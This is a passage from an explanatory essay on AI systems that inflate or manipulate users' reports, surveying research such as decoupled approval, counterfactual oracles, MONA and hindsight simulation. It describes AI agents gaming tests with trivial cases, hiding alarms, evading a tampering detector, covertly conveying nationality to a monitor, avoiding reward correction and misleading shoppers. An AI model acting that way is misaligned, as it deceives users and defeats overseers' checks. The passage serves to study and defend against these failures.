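Suppose the AI is 90% sure that the user wants to keep the old records. If it asks, a user who wants them will say yes 95% of the time, and one who doesn't will say yes 5% of the time. The AI expects a yes with 86% probability, which would raise its estimate to 99.4%, and a no with 14% probability, which would lower it to 32.1%. Its expected estimate after asking is still 90%. As *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out, an AI can often predict which way its estimate will move, but it can't expect the estimate to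 rise on average, because the less likely answer would move it further.

The reader proposed that the AI ask whichever question would give it the most useful information. It would have no reason to ask a question if it could already predict the user's answer with certainty.

Armstrong replied that this rule is the same as his definition of an unriggable process, and that a developer can't just assume it holds. If the program counts a user's yes as permission, the AI can gain by asking even when it knows the answer, like the agent that walked to the mother. He also argued that asking someone about their preferences teaches the AI about those preferences, teaches the person about them, and leads the person to form new ones. He saw no clear way to separate these three effects, or to distinguish manipulating someone from helping them work out what they want.

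The reader agreed that people must be able to form new preferences, but thought the AI didn't need to predict them. It could act on its best current guess and accept whatever changes the user made. This would remove the incentive to plan a manipulative question. But if a developer also trained the AI to raise the user's reports, then even without any prediction by the AI, training could still reinforce questions that happened to create easily satisfied preferences.

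*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* argues that a person's preferences aren't simply facts about the universe, so an AI can't learn them from behaviour without assumptions about how the two are connected. If those assumptions are wrong, the AI can obey the rules of probability and still manipulate the user.

### The heroin example

Armstrong's *Heroin model* illustrates this with an AI that can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The AI treats the person's preferences as a fact it can't influence, so by its own assumptions it can't rig what it learns. It also assumes that people act rationally on their preferences.

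At first the AI has little information about people, but it assigns a probability of 0.45 to their strongly disliking heroin (forcing it on them is worth −2 and not forcing it +2) and 0.45 to their mildly disliking it (−1 and +1). Even if the remaining 0.10 all went to a strong liking (+2 and −2), forcing heroin on them would be worth 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.10 × 2 = −1.15, compared with +1.15 for not forcing it, so the AI leaves them alone.

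The AI then learns that someone who has had heroin forced on them will desperately seek more, while someone who hasn't will mildly avoid it. If people are rational, the only preference that explains both facts is that the person strongly likes heroin if the AI forces it on them and mildly dislikes it otherwise. Forcing the drug on the person is now worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1, so the AI forces it on them.

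The AI behaved worse as its predictions improved. More data wouldn't have fixed this, because any behaviour can look rational if the AI attributes complicated enough preferences to the person. The AI needed to assume that heroin overrides what people want, so that it wouldn't treat someone's craving after taking heroin as evidence that they had wanted it beforehand.

A commenter on *Heroin model* found a gap in the argument. The person never chooses whether the AI forces the drug on them, so their behaviour can't show how being forced compares with being left alone. They would behave the same way if being forced were worth 1,000 less, so the AI's decision depends on its initial assumptions. Armstrong replied that he had meant the intensity of the craving to indicate how large the reward was. The commenter answered that it might equally indicate how bad it is to go without, and Armstrong agreed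 that this was a good point. The figures of 2 and 1 are therefore an extra assumption, and a different one could lead the AI to leave the person alone.

In Armstrong's next example, once the person is addicted, the AI could name any goal it liked and offer them heroin for confirming that the goal was theirs. If the AI assumes that the person is rational and that a single dose matters little in the long run, it will take their confirmation as sincere. The commenter expected a precise version of this argument to have a flaw too, for the same reason as before. In a milder version without a drug, an AI could tell a user who has been working on the repair until midnight that they can go home as soon as they confirm that a temporary patch is good enough.

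## Removing the AI's influence on the reports it is trained on

Several training methods aim to prevent an AI from raising its reward by persuading the user to report a higher estimate. The AI can still influence the user, but if the method works, the AI has no incentive to inflate the report.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a paper on intention in AI systems, offers a test for such incentives. An AI has an incentive to control something, such as the user's belief, if choosing its effect on that thing separately from its effects on everything else would change its reward. In a causal diagram, this requires a chain of arrows from the AI's action to the belief and from there to the reward. A developer can't stop users from forming beliefs about what they read, but can decide which reports count as reward.

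### Scoring plans with a fixed model of the user

One way to break the chain is to fit a model to the reports the user has already given and have the AI score its plans with that model. The AI predicts the situation each plan would lead to, and the model rates it. The reports that the plan would cause play no part. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. At time *k*, the AI scores a later situation S_t by

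R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of R(S_t; Θ_t)

where Θ_k is the model as it stands now and Θ_t is the model at the later time, which the AI might have changed by then.

Suppose the model has learned from reports that the user gave before reading any summaries. It rates the repaired system at 0.45. If the AI chooses "reassure" instead, the fault remains, so the model gives 0.25 if its input shows that the user has stopped looking for faults and 0.30 if not. The AI makes the repair in either case. But if some of the training reports followed cheerful summaries, the model may have learned to rate a reassured user's situation at 0.70.

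The AI could also interfere with the model's inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and appears to have arrived without moving. If the model of the user receives only the readings from an alarm panel, the AI can raise the score by switching off the alarms. One remedy is to base the score on the AI's beliefs about the system instead of the panel, since an AI that has switched off the alarms may still predict that the system will fail. The model then has to interpret those beliefs correctly, which is as hard as getting an AI to report what it knows.

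The user may later want to correct the model, and an AI that plans ahead might try to prevent this. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function favours rocks. The agent can visit the user to have the reward function corrected, or change it by standing on certain squares.

| How the agent plans | What it does at its best |
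|---|---|
| It maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| It uses the present function and allows for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It uses the present function and plans as if that will never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

This theoretical analysis of ideal agents assumes that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. That may be true of a model on a server, but the user also acts on their own beliefs. Suppose the AI falsely warns that the deadline is now earlier, so the user works faster and has a 0.50 chance of success. The fixed model will score this higher than the repair, because the system really is more likely to work. The AI therefore no longer gains by changing the report, but it can still gain by manipulating the user's behaviour.

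The model's ordinary errors also remain, as does the selection effect when an AI searches many plans. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods prevent tampering but leave open how to specify a good reward function. Updating the model with new reports could reduce its errors, but would also pass on any inflation in those reports.

### Judging one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, keep asking the user for new ratings but break the link between an action and its own rating. At each step, the policy picks two actions independently. The AI carries out one of them, *a*, and the user rates the other, *k*, taking its long-term consequences into account. Training then adjusts the policy by

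θ_new = θ + α d̃ ∇ log π_θ(*k* | *s*)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the size of the adjustment, and d̃ is the recorded rating. The last term is the direction of change that makes *k* more likely in situation *s*. The ordinary method is the same except that the user rates the action the AI took, so *k* = *a*.

Tampering gains nothing on average if it adds the same amount to the rating whatever the user is rating:

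d̃ = δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*

where δ is the honest rating and *c* is the corruption, which may depend on what the AI did. Since the policy picks *a* and *k* independently, the corruption doesn't favour any particular *k*, and its effects on the policy cancel out.

Suppose the AI picks "repair" and "reassure" equally often, and the user honestly rates them at 0.45 and 0.25. After reading the empty summary, the user adds 0.45 to every rating.

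| What the AI did | Rating of "repair" | Rating of "reassure" |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Reassure | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.475 |

Ordinary training compares the 0.45 reported after a repair with the 0.70 reported after reassurance, so it favours "reassure". Decoupled training compares the averages, which differ by 0.20 in favour of "repair", the same difference as in the honest ratings.

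The condition fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of those same actions in particular. If the summary persuades the user only that summaries are useful, "repair" keeps its 0.45 while "reassure" averages 0.475, and training favours "reassure". But if the AI had been reassuring less than about 44% of the time, the average for "reassure" would be below 0.45 and training would favour "repair". Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they leave this for later work.

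Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a three-dimensional simulated world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the recorded feedback, and the agent can change it by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback was ever more than 10 away from the true feedback.

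| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Switching from ordinary rewards to approval produced most of the improvement. Agents trained on approval consider only the immediate rating, so they tampered when they happened to meet the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Adding decoupling reduced tampering further, from 26% to 12% in a version with a different learning algorithm.

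A neural network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can give accurate ratings this way. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it harder, because they have to imagine the consequences of an action that nobody took. For instance, after the AI spent an hour repairing a fault, the user might have to judge what would have happened if it had written a summary instead. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than any person could rate.

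### Rewarding reports that the AI's messages can't reach

A developer can also reward the AI only when the user hasn't seen its messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke apply this idea in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle chooses each answer as if nobody will read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a subsystem occasionally hides the answer from users, and the oracle always gives the answer that would best predict events in those cases. Uesato and colleagues summarise the design as never training on an answer that a supervisor has seen.

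Scoring a forecast by what would happen if nobody read it removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a prediction of a bank run that causes one. It also means the AI is not penalized when a user acts on a warning. If the AI predicts that the disk will fill up before the deadline, the user can clear some space and prevent it without lowering the AI's reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates this with a diagram of two parallel worlds. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer, so the AI has no incentive to influence the actual one.

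In the repair task, the AI both changes the system and sends messages, so the developer has to treat the two separately. The software could withhold all messages in one session out of ten while leaving the AI's changes in place. Only the reports from those sessions would count as reward. "Repair" would still earn 0.45, but "reassure" would earn 0.30, because the user would never see the summary. The AI must not know in advance which sessions these are, or it could write differently in the others.

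Collecting the same number of usable reports this way takes ten times as many sessions. It also gives the AI no reward for useful messages. An honest explanation of the fault might help the user as much as a repair, but it would earn the same 0.30 as the empty summary.

A causal model could replace the withheld sessions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes rewarding only an action's effect along chosen causal paths. The developer compares the action with a default, and everything off those paths behaves as it would under the default. For the repair, the calculation would include the AI's changes to the system but assume that the user had read nothing from the AI. "Repair" then scores an improvement of 0.15 and "reassure" scores 0. The developer doesn't have to withhold any messages, but needs a model that correctly separates the effect of the AI's changes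 to the system from the effect of its messages on the user.

Everitt and colleagues describe a related method, in which the AI pursues the goals the user would have stated if the AI had followed a fixed, safe policy. This can lead the AI to ignore a genuine correction. Suppose the repair uncovers some old records and the user asks the AI to keep them. If the AI had followed a safe policy of leaving the system alone, the user would never have learned of the records or asked to keep them, so the AI may disregard the request.

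### Influence without an incentive

Removing the reward for influence doesn't stop the AI from misleading the user by accident. "Reassure" lowers the actual chance of success by 0.05, but it scores 0 under the path-specific method because the harm comes through the user's belief, which the calculation holds fixed. The AI therefore has no incentive to reassure the user or to avoid doing so.

This can affect which repair the AI picks. Suppose a second repair also silences the alarms. Its effect on the system alone would raise the chance of success to 0.46, but the user notices the quiet panel and stops work, so the actual chance is 0.38. The AI will prefer this repair to the original, at 0.45, because the calculation leaves out the user's reaction.

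*The Reasons that Agents Act* defines an agent as intentionally causing an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its objective. By that definition, the AI doesn't intentionally mislead the user here, but the user still stops work. In the apple experiment, the agent with true rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, yet the recorded feedback was wrong in 6% of its episodes.

Monitoring is more useful once the incentive to tamper is gone. Uesato and colleagues penalized agents when a detector caught them tampering. The penalty cut the tampering rate from 6% to 2% for the agent with true rewards, but it failed for the agent with ordinary rewards, which learned to evade the detector by moving both blocks a little at a time.

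An AI may also keep habits from earlier training. If the software withholds every message that counts towards reward, training doesn't reward the AI for changing how it writes, so a chatbot that learned from users' ratings to be reassuring could stay reassuring.

### Approval before the effects

An AI can also inflate a report over several steps, with early steps that only pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that removes the incentive for such plans. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The user estimates how much a step will help in the long run before seeing its effects, and nothing that happens later reinforces that step. In each situation *s*, the AI learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

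r_I(*s*, *a*) + r_A(*s*, *a*)

where r_I is any immediate reward and r_A is the user's forecast of the long-term benefit.

Suppose the AI changes the alarm panel in the first hour to hide minor alarms. In the second hour, the user sees a clean panel and reports 0.70. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, that report reinforces the change to the panel. Under MONA, the AI's reward for the change is only the user's forecast when the AI made it, perhaps 0.30, and the 0.70 reinforces only what the AI did in the second hour. The user doesn't have to recognise the trick, as long as they see no benefit in hiding alarms.

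Kosoy's hourly manoeuvres also limit how far ahead the AI aims, but the user reports at the end of the hour, after the AI has had time to influence the report. With MONA, the user gives the forecast first.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards reinforced earlier steps.

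In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model repeated one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, the test used a list already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. A model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on independent tests. The model already solved such problems well, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

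In the second setting, the model summarised each loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to approve it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this by describing applicants of one nationality more negatively, while the MONA model scored roughly 0.4. When the researchers swapped the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's didn't.

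A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, but it probably did not cause the ordinary model to hide it. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded these mentions instead of penalising them, and the results were much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. MONA also corrected an agent that initially always blocked the camera.

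### What the forecast may depend on

The forecast must not depend on what happens. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the language model make a decision from each summary and used the copy's score as the approval. The model then learned to convey nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary. Reports that users give after seeing the consequences could bring back the same incentive.

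The wording of the forecast matters too. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing it by safety. One of the safest is to have users predict how much the step would help if they completed the task themselves, which is close to the question behind a timeline report. It is also the most restrictive, because the AI gets credit only for steps the user could build on. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for users to assume the AI will continue the task, since people can judge many plans they couldn't carry out. But the forecast may then rise just because the AI seems capable.

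The restrictive version can still improve on the user's own work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if each forecast equals the true value of taking a step and then letting an expert continue, an AI that always picks the step with the highest forecast does at least as well as the expert. In the repair example, the AI makes the repair if the forecasts of how the user would do alone are accurate.

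The AI passes up good steps that the user doesn't understand. If reinstalling the database would give a 0.60 chance of success but the user forecasts 0.20, the AI makes the repair instead. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a move that top players at first thought was a blunder, made by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. They say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. In 2025 they thought more monitoring was a better choice for existing systems, and they presented MONA as preparation for more capable ones.

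*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result in the box-pushing grid and tested several kinds of approval, including approval from trained classifiers. The agents with learned approval never blocked the camera, but they became much worse at the task. The runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps and used one small environment. The results suggest that an imperfect imitation of the user's forecasts could make MONA safe but not very useful, though longer training might change this.

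### When a single step persuades

Under MONA, the AI still has an incentive to persuade the user within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the AI no longer has an incentive to control later situations and rewards, but it still has an incentive to control the approval of its current action. They note that the AI could try to make a human rater believe that the action will turn out well.

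MONA therefore protects against "reassure" only if the user gives the forecast before reading the summary. Letting the AI explain its step before the forecast is also risky, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that explanations can make this kind of exploitation more likely.

Decoupled approval doesn't solve this either, because a persuasive description raises the rating of the action it describes even if the AI never carries out that action. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making steps small enough for people to judge accurately, and combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate what an AI does. They argue that exploitation within one step is often easier to detect than a plan spread over many, but call this a pragmatic argument. The argument is weakest for persuasion, because users may not notice it.

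### Users whose values change

Some of the AI's influence on the user is welcome, though these designs mostly try to exclude it. A user may start out wanting a quick patch, learn from the AI why the system keeps failing, and decide to replace it. The new preference may be better informed. A fixed model would still favour the patch until someone updated it, and a reward based on what the user would have wanted without the explanation would always favour it.

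*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this problem formally. It replaces the usual single reward function, R(*s*, *a*, *s*′), for taking action *a* in situation *s* and arriving in *s*′, with a family of functions, R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where θ represents the user's current values. The AI's actions may change θ, so the same event can be good by the user's earlier values and bad by their later ones.

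Suppose the user values the patch at 0.6 and replacement at 0.5, and that an honest explanation of the fault would change these values to 0.3 and 0.8. If the AI goes by the original values, it installs the patch and has no reason to explain anything. If it goes by the final values, it explains the fault and replaces the system, for a value of 0.8. But it could do better by persuading the user that a patch is all anyone could want, so that they value it at 0.95. A rule against changing the user's values at all would prevent this, but it would also rule out the honest explanation.

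The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for such cases and concludes that all "may either fail to avoid undesirable influence or are impractically risk-averse". It does not prove that every possible objective has the same fault, although it says that the trade-offs "seem inherent" to choosing any objective. A developer therefore has to decide which changes in a user's values are legitimate. Reports alone can't settle that, because a user may be as satisfied after a manipulative explanation as after an honest one.

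## Using actual results to correct and check reports

A user can also report later, after seeing the consequences. By then, an empty summary from hours earlier should have little effect on the report. But waiting is slow, and the user has to live through every failure the AI learns from. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences instead. After the user has talked to the AI and chosen what to do, a second model simulates the result, and the user sees it before rating the AI.

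### Foresight and hindsight

Let *s* be the state of the world when the conversation ends and *z* the user's state of mind. EU(*s*, *z*) is the utility the user can expect from then on. It depends on *z* because the user's beliefs affect what they do next. With slightly simpler notation, the two kinds of report are

foresight value = E_{s∼b(z)} [EU(*s*, *z*)]

hindsight value = E_{s∼P} [EU(*s*, *z*)]

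where b(*z*) is what the user believes about the state of the world and P is what the simulator believes. The AI can raise the foresight value by changing the user's beliefs. It can't raise the hindsight value this way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input.

In the repair example, the user reads the empty summary and reports 0.70. An accurate simulator starts from a system that is still faulty and a user who has stopped looking for the fault, so the repair fails in 75 of 100 simulated runs. If the user reports 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, the average reward is 0.25 for "reassure" and 0.45 for "repair". The harm from the user relaxing therefore lowers the AI's reward, whereas a path-specific reward would exclude this harm.

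Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about how far ahead the user needs to see. They assume that the user compares two sessions after seeing *N* steps of consequences, and is more likely to choose the better one when the difference is larger. The steps the user hasn't seen can change that difference by at most

γ^{N+1}(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 for *N* = 0 and about 0.1 for *N* = 43. Given a long enough view, the user therefore chooses almost as if they had seen everything. The theorem covers only the error from stopping early, and doesn't apply to a simulator that gets the consequences wrong or a user who misunderstands them.

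### Shopping with a chatbot

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people about products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs an item with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and buys one of three items or nothing. The chatbot can see each item's features but the customer can't. Buying nothing has a true utility of 0, and buying an item without the feature has a utility of −1. For a suitable item, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid.

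A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the results. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 of its preferences between pairs of conversations for training. One group of chatbots learned from preferences given straight after the conversation, and another from preferences given after the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. For one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, the results on a scale from −1 to 1 were:

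| Feedback used in training | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After results from the large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After results from a small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The first chatbot learned to claim that items had features they lacked. Its customers were almost completely satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. The small simulator was the chatbot's own underlying model. It predicted results less accurately but still produced a useful chatbot.

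The researchers then gave 200 people shopping scenarios with chatbots built on Llama-3-8B. Each person asked about features and prices, read answers generated in advance, made a buying decision and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought an item then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
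|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed between the chatbots, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with true utility.

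The study is good evidence that real people can be satisfied with harmful advice until they see the result. It is weaker evidence about training on human reports, because a language model supplied the training preferences and people judged only the finished chatbots. In a separate check, though, the model's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. The purchases were also imaginary, and one fact about the item was enough to show whether the advice had been good.

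### When hindsight doesn't help

The user can correct only for consequences they see. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks. The purchase scored 770/950 = 0.81 under the study's formula, but a customer who learns only about the item they bought has no reason to give it less than full marks. Similarly, a user who checked only whether a system was running would not notice that a repair had silently deleted old records.

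Ratings and true utility agreed more closely when users saw the features of every item, including those they hadn't bought. A developer can show users this information for a shop with three televisions, but showing a user how every other possible repair would have turned out would be much harder.

The simulator may also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, since those errors don't depend on what the AI tells the user. But training can still favour actions that the simulator overrates, such as silencing the alarms if the simulator treats a quiet panel as evidence of a working system. The small simulator's success in the shopping task is only mildly reassuring, because predicting whether a television has 8K resolution is much easier than predicting whether a fault will return.

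Finally, a user can know the result and still misjudge the AI's part in it. Suppose the repair fails and the AI says the hardware was beyond repair. If the user believes this, they may give the AI a high rating for trying. A developer could avoid this by recording whether the system worked and ignoring the rating.

### Training on results alone

If results replace reports completely, the AI gains nothing by changing the user's beliefs unless doing so changes the result. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can train on results alone when the AI forecasts public events. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about the news. For each question, the model read only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability. A separate model read later articles and decided whether the event had happened.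 The training reward was the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule. The forecasts couldn't influence the second model's decision because it never saw them.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training reduced the average Brier penalty from 0.247 to 0.179. The original model was barely better than answering 50% every time, which would score 0.25. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.22 to 0.10. The trained model also did better than a related model seven times its size, which had a penalty of 0.211.

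Turtel and colleagues avoided the delay by using events that had already happened. A developer could train a forecaster on records of old repairs and have it estimate the chance of success after each of the AI's actions. Its estimates would arrive immediately, and the AI couldn't raise them by reassuring the user. But old records contain few examples of the AI's new tricks, so the forecaster might overrate those tricks until it had learned from new failures. Turtel and colleagues have not yet evaluated continued training on new results.

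New results arrive slowly. A user who finishes one repair a day would need more than a year to produce 400 results, and each result is only a single yes or no after hours of work. Results also can't replace reports about values, because no event shows how much a partial repair is worth to the user.

A result is more informative when it can be compared with a prediction. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) have an AI predict whether each of its answers will succeed, then give extra weight in training to the answers it mispredicted. After ordinary training on science questions, 34% of the answers the AI expected to be right were wrong. Doubling the weight of mispredicted answers reduced this to 24%, with similar accuracy.

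A developer could look for the same mismatches in a user's reports, since "reassure" tends to produce high reports followed by failures. But if users are well calibrated, 30% of the repairs they rate at 0.70 will still fail, so one failure is only weak evidence that the AI inflated the report.

### Auditing the reports

To detect inflation, a developer needs results from a sample of sessions, even if training uses only reports. Before the AI starts work, the developer should:

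1. Choose some sessions at random and keep them out of training, without letting the AI know which they are.
2. Record each report, when the user gave it, and which of the AI's messages the user had read.
3. Follow every chosen session to its deadline, including any that the user abandons.
4. Have someone who hasn't read the AI's messages decide whether the system works.

The simplest check compares the average report with the success rate. If users report a 0.70 chance of success in each of 20 sessions, about 14 sessions should succeed, but only about five will if the true chance is 0.25. If the reports were accurate, five or fewer successes would occur in about one of every 23,000 sets of 20 sessions, so a few dozen sessions are more than enough to reveal a gap this large.

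Smaller gaps require many more sessions. If the success rate is *p*, its standard error over *n* independent sessions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A gap of *g* equals two standard errors when

*n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*g*²

For a success rate near one half, this gives:

| Gap between average report and success rate | Sessions for the gap to equal two standard errors | Sessions for an 80% chance of detecting it |
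|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The last column is about twice the middle one because chance can make a gap look smaller than it is. With 400 sessions, a true gap of 0.05 would show up as more than two standard errors only about half the time.

These figures assume the sessions are independent. If ten users each contribute 40 sessions, and results from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 sessions provide only about as much information as 80 independent ones. Recruiting more users would therefore help more than following the same users for longer.

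An average can also hide a large gap for a few people. In the earlier example, where the AI reassures only the most trusting 2% of users, the average gap is 0.009, and detecting it would take about 12,000 sessions. But those users would account for about 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and their gap of 0.45 would be obvious in those 20. To find it, the developer has to examine those users separately, for example by grouping sessions according to how much the user relies on the AI. The developer should choose the groups in advance, because among 20 groups with no real gap, about one will show a gap of at least two standard errors by chance.

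### Following the gap during training

Inflation may appear only later in training, so the developer should audit repeatedly and plot reports and results together. This can reveal the problem before the success rate alone would. Suppose the AI moves from always repairing to reassuring half the time. The average report rises from 0.45 to 0.575 while the success rate falls from 0.45 to 0.35. With 100 sessions at each stage, the fall in the success rate is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. But the gap between the average report and the success rate is now 0.225, which is more than four standard errors.

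The developer could then return to the last version with a small gap and change the training. But if they keep adjusting until the gap disappears on the same sessions, the audit becomes a target and is less reliable. A second set of sessions, held back until the end, would better test whether the problem is gone.

Subtracting the measured gap from every report is also a poor solution. Suppose half of the 0.70 reports follow real repairs, which succeed 70% of the time, and half follow empty summaries, with a success rate of 25%. The overall success rate is 47.5%, so the developer replaces every 0.70 with 0.475. Both kinds of session still earn the same reward, and the AI has no more reason than before to choose the real repair.

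### Telling inflation from honest error

Reports can exceed results even when the AI has done nothing to inflate them. Suppose users working alone report 0.40 on average and succeed 30% of the time, while users with the AI report 0.55 and succeed 40% of the time. Users overestimate by 0.15 with the AI and by 0.10 without it, so the AI inflated reports by only 0.05. To measure this inflation, the developer has to assign sessions at random to the two conditions. Each condition needs about 800 sessions for a difference of 0.05 between the overestimates to equal two standard errors.

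A second reporter can provide a quicker check, since nobody has to wait for the deadline. This could be an engineer who inspects the system and its logs but hasn't seen the AI's messages. If the user reports 0.70 and the engineer reports 0.25, the messages may have misled the user. This comparison also needs fewer sessions, because two people's reports on the same system usually differ by less than a forecast differs from a yes-or-no result. For example, if the differences between their reports have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average difference of 0.05 equals two standard errors after 36 sessions.

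But the user may be right. If an honest explanation from the AI has improved the user's estimate, an engineer who hasn't read it will be wrong. Only results can show whose estimate was closer. The engineer also has no advantage over the user if the AI has altered the logs.

To score timeline reports, which assume that the user carries on alone, the developer has to hand control back to the user in some sessions. The software should choose these sessions at random after the user has reported, so that the choice can't affect the report. If it hands back control in one session out of ten, collecting 400 results takes 4,000 sessions. If further help would have raised the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.60, about 60 more repairs will fail than if the help had continued.

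### A trial with software developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has used random assignment to compare people's estimates with results. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

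| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

Nobody had trained the AI tools to raise these estimates, so the gap is honest error by the programmers. Reports can be this far from the truth even before training influences them. A developer who had trained an AI on the programmers' estimates of time saved would have rewarded it for help that slowed people down.

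Hindsight hardly improved the estimates. The programmers knew how long the finished work had taken, but no one did the same task under both conditions, so they still had to imagine how long it would have taken under the other one. A user who knows that a repair succeeded may find it just as hard to say how much the AI contributed.

The trial also shows why an audit should compare averages as well as correlations. The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed up their work. Someone who checked only the correlations would have thought the forecasts were fairly good.

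With 246 tasks, the size of the slowdown remained uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the programmers' estimate of a 20% saving was far outside that range. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the slowdown to other settings, because these programmers knew their large projects unusually well.

The error isn't always in the same direction, so a developer can't correct these reports by assuming that people always exaggerate. The review *Quantifying the Expectation–Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which participants finished a simple programming task 56% faster but estimated a gain of about 35%. It also cites a study of 252 doctors who used AI to write their clinical notes. About 87% thought the AI had saved them time, but their impressions had no overall relationship with the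 measured change.

### When people won't work without the AI

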